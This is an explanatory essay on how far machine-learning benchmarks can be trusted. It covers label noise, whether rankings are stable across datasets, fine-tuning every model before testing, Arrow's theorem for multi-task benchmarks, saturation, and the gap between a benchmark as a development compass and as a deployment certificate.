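A majority vote among three people raises the accuracy of a label from q to 3q² − 2q³, which multiplies the average count by 1 + 2q(1 − q). This factor is never more than 1.5, and it is 1.32 when each person is right 80% of the time. The same money would buy single labels for three times as many items. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of items, so the extra items are worth a factor of about √3, or 1.73, which is more than voting can gain.

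This comparison gives the intuition. Dorner and Hardt prove the result using Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading average shrinks as a sample grows. Their proof covers only large budgets. For smaller ones, they checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, lead and label quality by computer, and a single label was best every time.

The result depends on several assumptions. Labels must be at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. The example with A and B breaks this condition. Voting must not improve the labels in a way that especially favours the better classifier, and unlabelled items must cost next to nothing. Dorner and Hardt do not extend their advice to estimating a classifier's exact accuracy.

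Salaudeen and Hardt cite the theorem as confirming that benchmarks do not seem to need clean labels, but it supports this claim only in part. ImageNot has 1,000 classes, and Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of more than two classes, where a vote among several labels might carry more information. They also study classifiers that have already finished training, while ImageNot's networks were trained on noisy labels too. Finally, Dorner and Hardt assume that each new label is a fresh draw from a crowd, whereas repeating caption matching would produce the same mistake every time.

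### Ranking as the purpose of a benchmark

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to rank models. The fact that rankings carry over better than scores is not enough to show this, and his argument also relies on how researchers have used benchmarks. Model builders often looked for promising architectures on CIFAR-10 and then scaled them up for ImageNet. This worked because designs ranked largely the same on both datasets. CIFAR-10 accuracies were of little use for predicting ImageNet accuracies, but model builders did not need them for that.

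Freiesleben and Zezulka analyse the same issue with tools from psychological testing, where researchers have long asked what a test score entitles them to conclude. In their account, a benchmark result supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, each of which needs evidence. To get from ImageNet results to progress in image classification, they argue, one has to make three inferences:

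- **Generalization**, from the test images to new images of the same kind. This requires the usual conditions for a sound test score.
- **Extrapolation**, from ImageNet to other image classification benchmarks. This requires results to hold up on other data and related problems, and to be informative about results under other metrics.
- **Conceptualization**, from a set of benchmarks to the task of image classification itself. This requires the benchmark problem, its classes and its metric to capture what people mean by classifying images well.

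Scores on ImageNet don't extrapolate to other data, because a model's error rate can change sharply on a closely related dataset. Rankings can, since models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the other image benchmarks that Freiesleben and Zezulka consider. This is a weaker conclusion, but the evidence supports it, and Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that it is enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress in computer vision. Fang and colleagues' practical datasets suggest that even this conclusion needs limits on which other datasets it covers.

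Restricting the claim to rankings helps less with conceptualization. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that the original challenge's rule of five guesses per image can produce odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model would be marked right if it guessed that breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". If the dog was sitting in a street, a model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would be marked wrong, although its guesses are far more sensible. Benchmarks that shared such a flaw could produce matching rankings that did not reflect what people want from image classification.

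For some benchmarks, the scores matter more than the rankings. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, Freiesleben and Zezulka's other example, 160 submitted models used surveys of American families to predict how their teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. The ranking was unreliable. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time. But the sociologists mainly wanted to know how predictable such outcomes were, and the low scores of all the models were evidence about that regardless of which one ranked first.

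Salaudeen and Hardt limit their conclusion to benchmarks used as a tool for advancing science, and warn against assuming that it extends to benchmarks meant to give valid scores of what a model can do.

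## Whether rankings can be trusted for language models and deployment decisions

In the ImageNot experiment, every architecture was trained on the same images and tested on one task. Comparisons of language models usually meet neither condition. Developers choose their own training text and often keep it secret, and people compare the models on dozens of tasks. A model's rank can therefore depend on how closely its training text resembled the test and on how the task scores are combined into one ranking.

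### Unequal preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the effect of training that resembles the test. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or pick the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Unlike leaking the test questions, this doesn't show the model any of them, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

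They tested 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into chatbots, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The two benchmarks were among the most influential of 2022 to 2024: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has maths word problems. They split the models at November 2023, about when developers began to report practices of this kind, and fitted the equation

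A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy still rose with computation, so fine-tuning had not simply pushed all the models to the same score. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the rankings and a maximum of 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16.

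To test whether the newer models had just memorised leaked questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared on the same questions. When they removed the listed options from MMLU, the lead there mostly disappeared. The lead seems to have come mostly from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

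Whether such a lead is real depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants maths problems solved today should take the model that already solves them, however it learned to. Skill at multiple choice is less useful outside exams. A company that plans to fine-tune a model needs to know how the models rank after fine-tuning, which may differ from the ordinary ranking.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

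Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the spread of altitude training around the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The city is 2,340 metres above sea level, so runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the remedy by fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked on average 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% after. Before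 fine-tuning, even benchmarks for the same skill often gave different rankings. For the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning did not produce this agreement. Base models that predicted ordinary text better before any fine-tuning tended to rank higher on benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The relationship was weaker for models already trained to follow instructions, with an average τ of 0.51.

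Much of the agreement in rankings may come from large models beating small ones, which is little help in predicting how two models of similar size would rank. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning, a single factor that rose with training computation accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple choice, and Zhang and colleagues had dropped six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models did not improve.

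The choice of fine-tuning data also affects benchmark scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of harder maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs no separate training set. The model first learns the format from one example with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often over repeated attempts.

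To address the concern that practising on the test questions is cheating, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. They then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored 27 points higher than the original model on average. After equal preparation the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, was still ahead.

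Equal preparation might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, treats competition between developers as a game and proves that under current benchmarks it has no Nash equilibrium, which means that some developer can always gain by changing only its own strategy. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

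All this requires access to the models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many benchmarks no longer come with training data and that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy. The remedy is therefore hardest to apply to closed commercial models, including some of the strongest.

### Combining many tasks

Even with perfectly prepared models, a multi-task benchmark has to combine many rankings into one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others, such as HELM, use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by how often they beat a rival.

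Suppose that model A beats model B on tasks 1 and 2, and B beats A on task 3. A has the better mean rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now two more models, C and D, enter. They trail both A and B on the first two tasks but fall between them on the third:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

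B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on two of the three tasks. A's loss on task 3 used to lower it by one place and now lowers it by three. Counting wins gives the same result because, without ties, a model in place r among m beats m − r others.

C and D might just be slightly weaker versions of B from the same developer, who could then put B in first place by releasing them. This is a reason to doubt the new order, even though one could argue that adding C and D shows how badly A does on task 3.

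A different way of combining ranks would not remove the difficulty altogether. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting from 1950, applies to any benchmark that combines rankings from at least three tasks for at least three models. Zhang and Hardt show that no such benchmark can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the outcome regardless of the others.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
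- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

The example with A and B breaks the third condition.

Averaging scores across tasks avoids the problem with added models, but random label noise can reverse the resulting order, even though it doesn't change the expected order on a single benchmark like ImageNot. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, so that A is ahead by one point on average. If 30% of the first task's test labels become random, A's expected lead on that task shrinks to 7 points, and B moves ahead by half a point on average.

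Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagreed about the order of models, and how far irrelevant changes of this kind could shift the final ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, larger shifts were possible where the tasks disagreed more. These shifts are worst cases and need not arise by accident. Still, the overall winner is less secure on a benchmark that covers many different abilities, and a benchmark whose tasks all agree is stable only because it amounts to one task. Fine-tuning the models before the test eases the problem by making the tasks agree more, but the benchmark then no longer ranks the models as their developers released them.

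### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

A ranking is also of little use if the top models are effectively tied. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private.

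The count of 29 depends heavily on how they measured uncertainty. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of test questions with its square root. A benchmark with 10,000 questions thus counts as having 100. With scores of 91% and 89%, the index is then 0.80, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions it would be practically zero. When they used the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how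 many are.

Akhtar and colleagues note that when a benchmark really measures a task, saturation may mean that models have solved it. But a saturated benchmark gives a buyer no guidance on the models most worth comparing.

Developers also choose which results to advertise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks highlighted in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. The study left out technical reports and model cards, where developers may give more comparable results. Still, someone reading only the announcements would often find no shared benchmark on which to rank two models, whereas a whole field reported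 results on ImageNet.

Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) presents Hardt as believing that today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In its description of his book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains that researchers made the mistake of putting test sets online and competing on them for years, although statistical theory required them to lock the sets away, and that the field advanced anyway.

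### Decisions that need a level

Suppose a regulator will approve a medical chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Three candidates give dangerous advice in 1 in 100, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The regulator should reject all three, even if a benchmark ranks them in the correct order.

Salaudeen and Hardt's claims for ImageNot do not cover deployment decisions, and Zhang and colleagues keep ordinary testing, without prior fine-tuning, for judging whether a model is ready for use. Which score is relevant also depends on the decision. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after their preparation. A hospital that would use the model unchanged needs the score from before preparation, while someone worried about what others could make the model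 do needs the score from after it. For that second purpose, the low score on the ordinary test would be falsely reassuring.

Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that the two camps in the debate over benchmarks are talking about different uses. Developers use a benchmark as a compass, to see whether they are improving. They need the rankings to hold, but the scores can drift. A certificate has to justify trust in a system, so the score itself must be meaningful in the setting where people will use the system. Problems start when people use a score produced to guide development as grounds for trusting a system.

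A developer who follows a misleading ranking loses some training time, but if an unready system passes a test and reaches the public, its users bear the harm. A company can run a pilot before committing to a system. Regulators have less room to experiment, and developers will optimise for whatever threshold the rules contain. Koyejo points out that certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but thinks people mostly do not yet know how to build them for open-ended AI systems.

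A certificate also needs construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Koyejo names *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for AI evaluation built around validity, among the works that brought this concern into machine learning. Koyejo is a co-author of that paper, and its first author is Salaudeen, who is also first author of the ImageNot study of rankings.

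The two positions overlap considerably. Koyejo accepts that benchmarks have driven progress, and cites as the cleanest evidence the new ImageNet test set, on which models' scores fell but their order held. Hardt and his co-authors accept that rankings do not establish readiness for deployment, and their work on language models shows that unequal preparation for a test can change the order. The two sides differ more in emphasis, on how far to trust rankings by default. Hardt treats ranking as the main thing benchmarks produce and looks for ways to repair it where it fails. Koyejo thinks the ImageNet result shows only that a stable order is possible, and that it has to be established separately for each benchmark.

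A ranking can help with a release decision if one of the ranked models has a known safety record. A regulator could then ask whether a new model is at least as safe as that one. This assumes that models rank the same in use as they do on the benchmark. ImageNot cannot provide evidence for that, because it compared rankings on two sets of web images.
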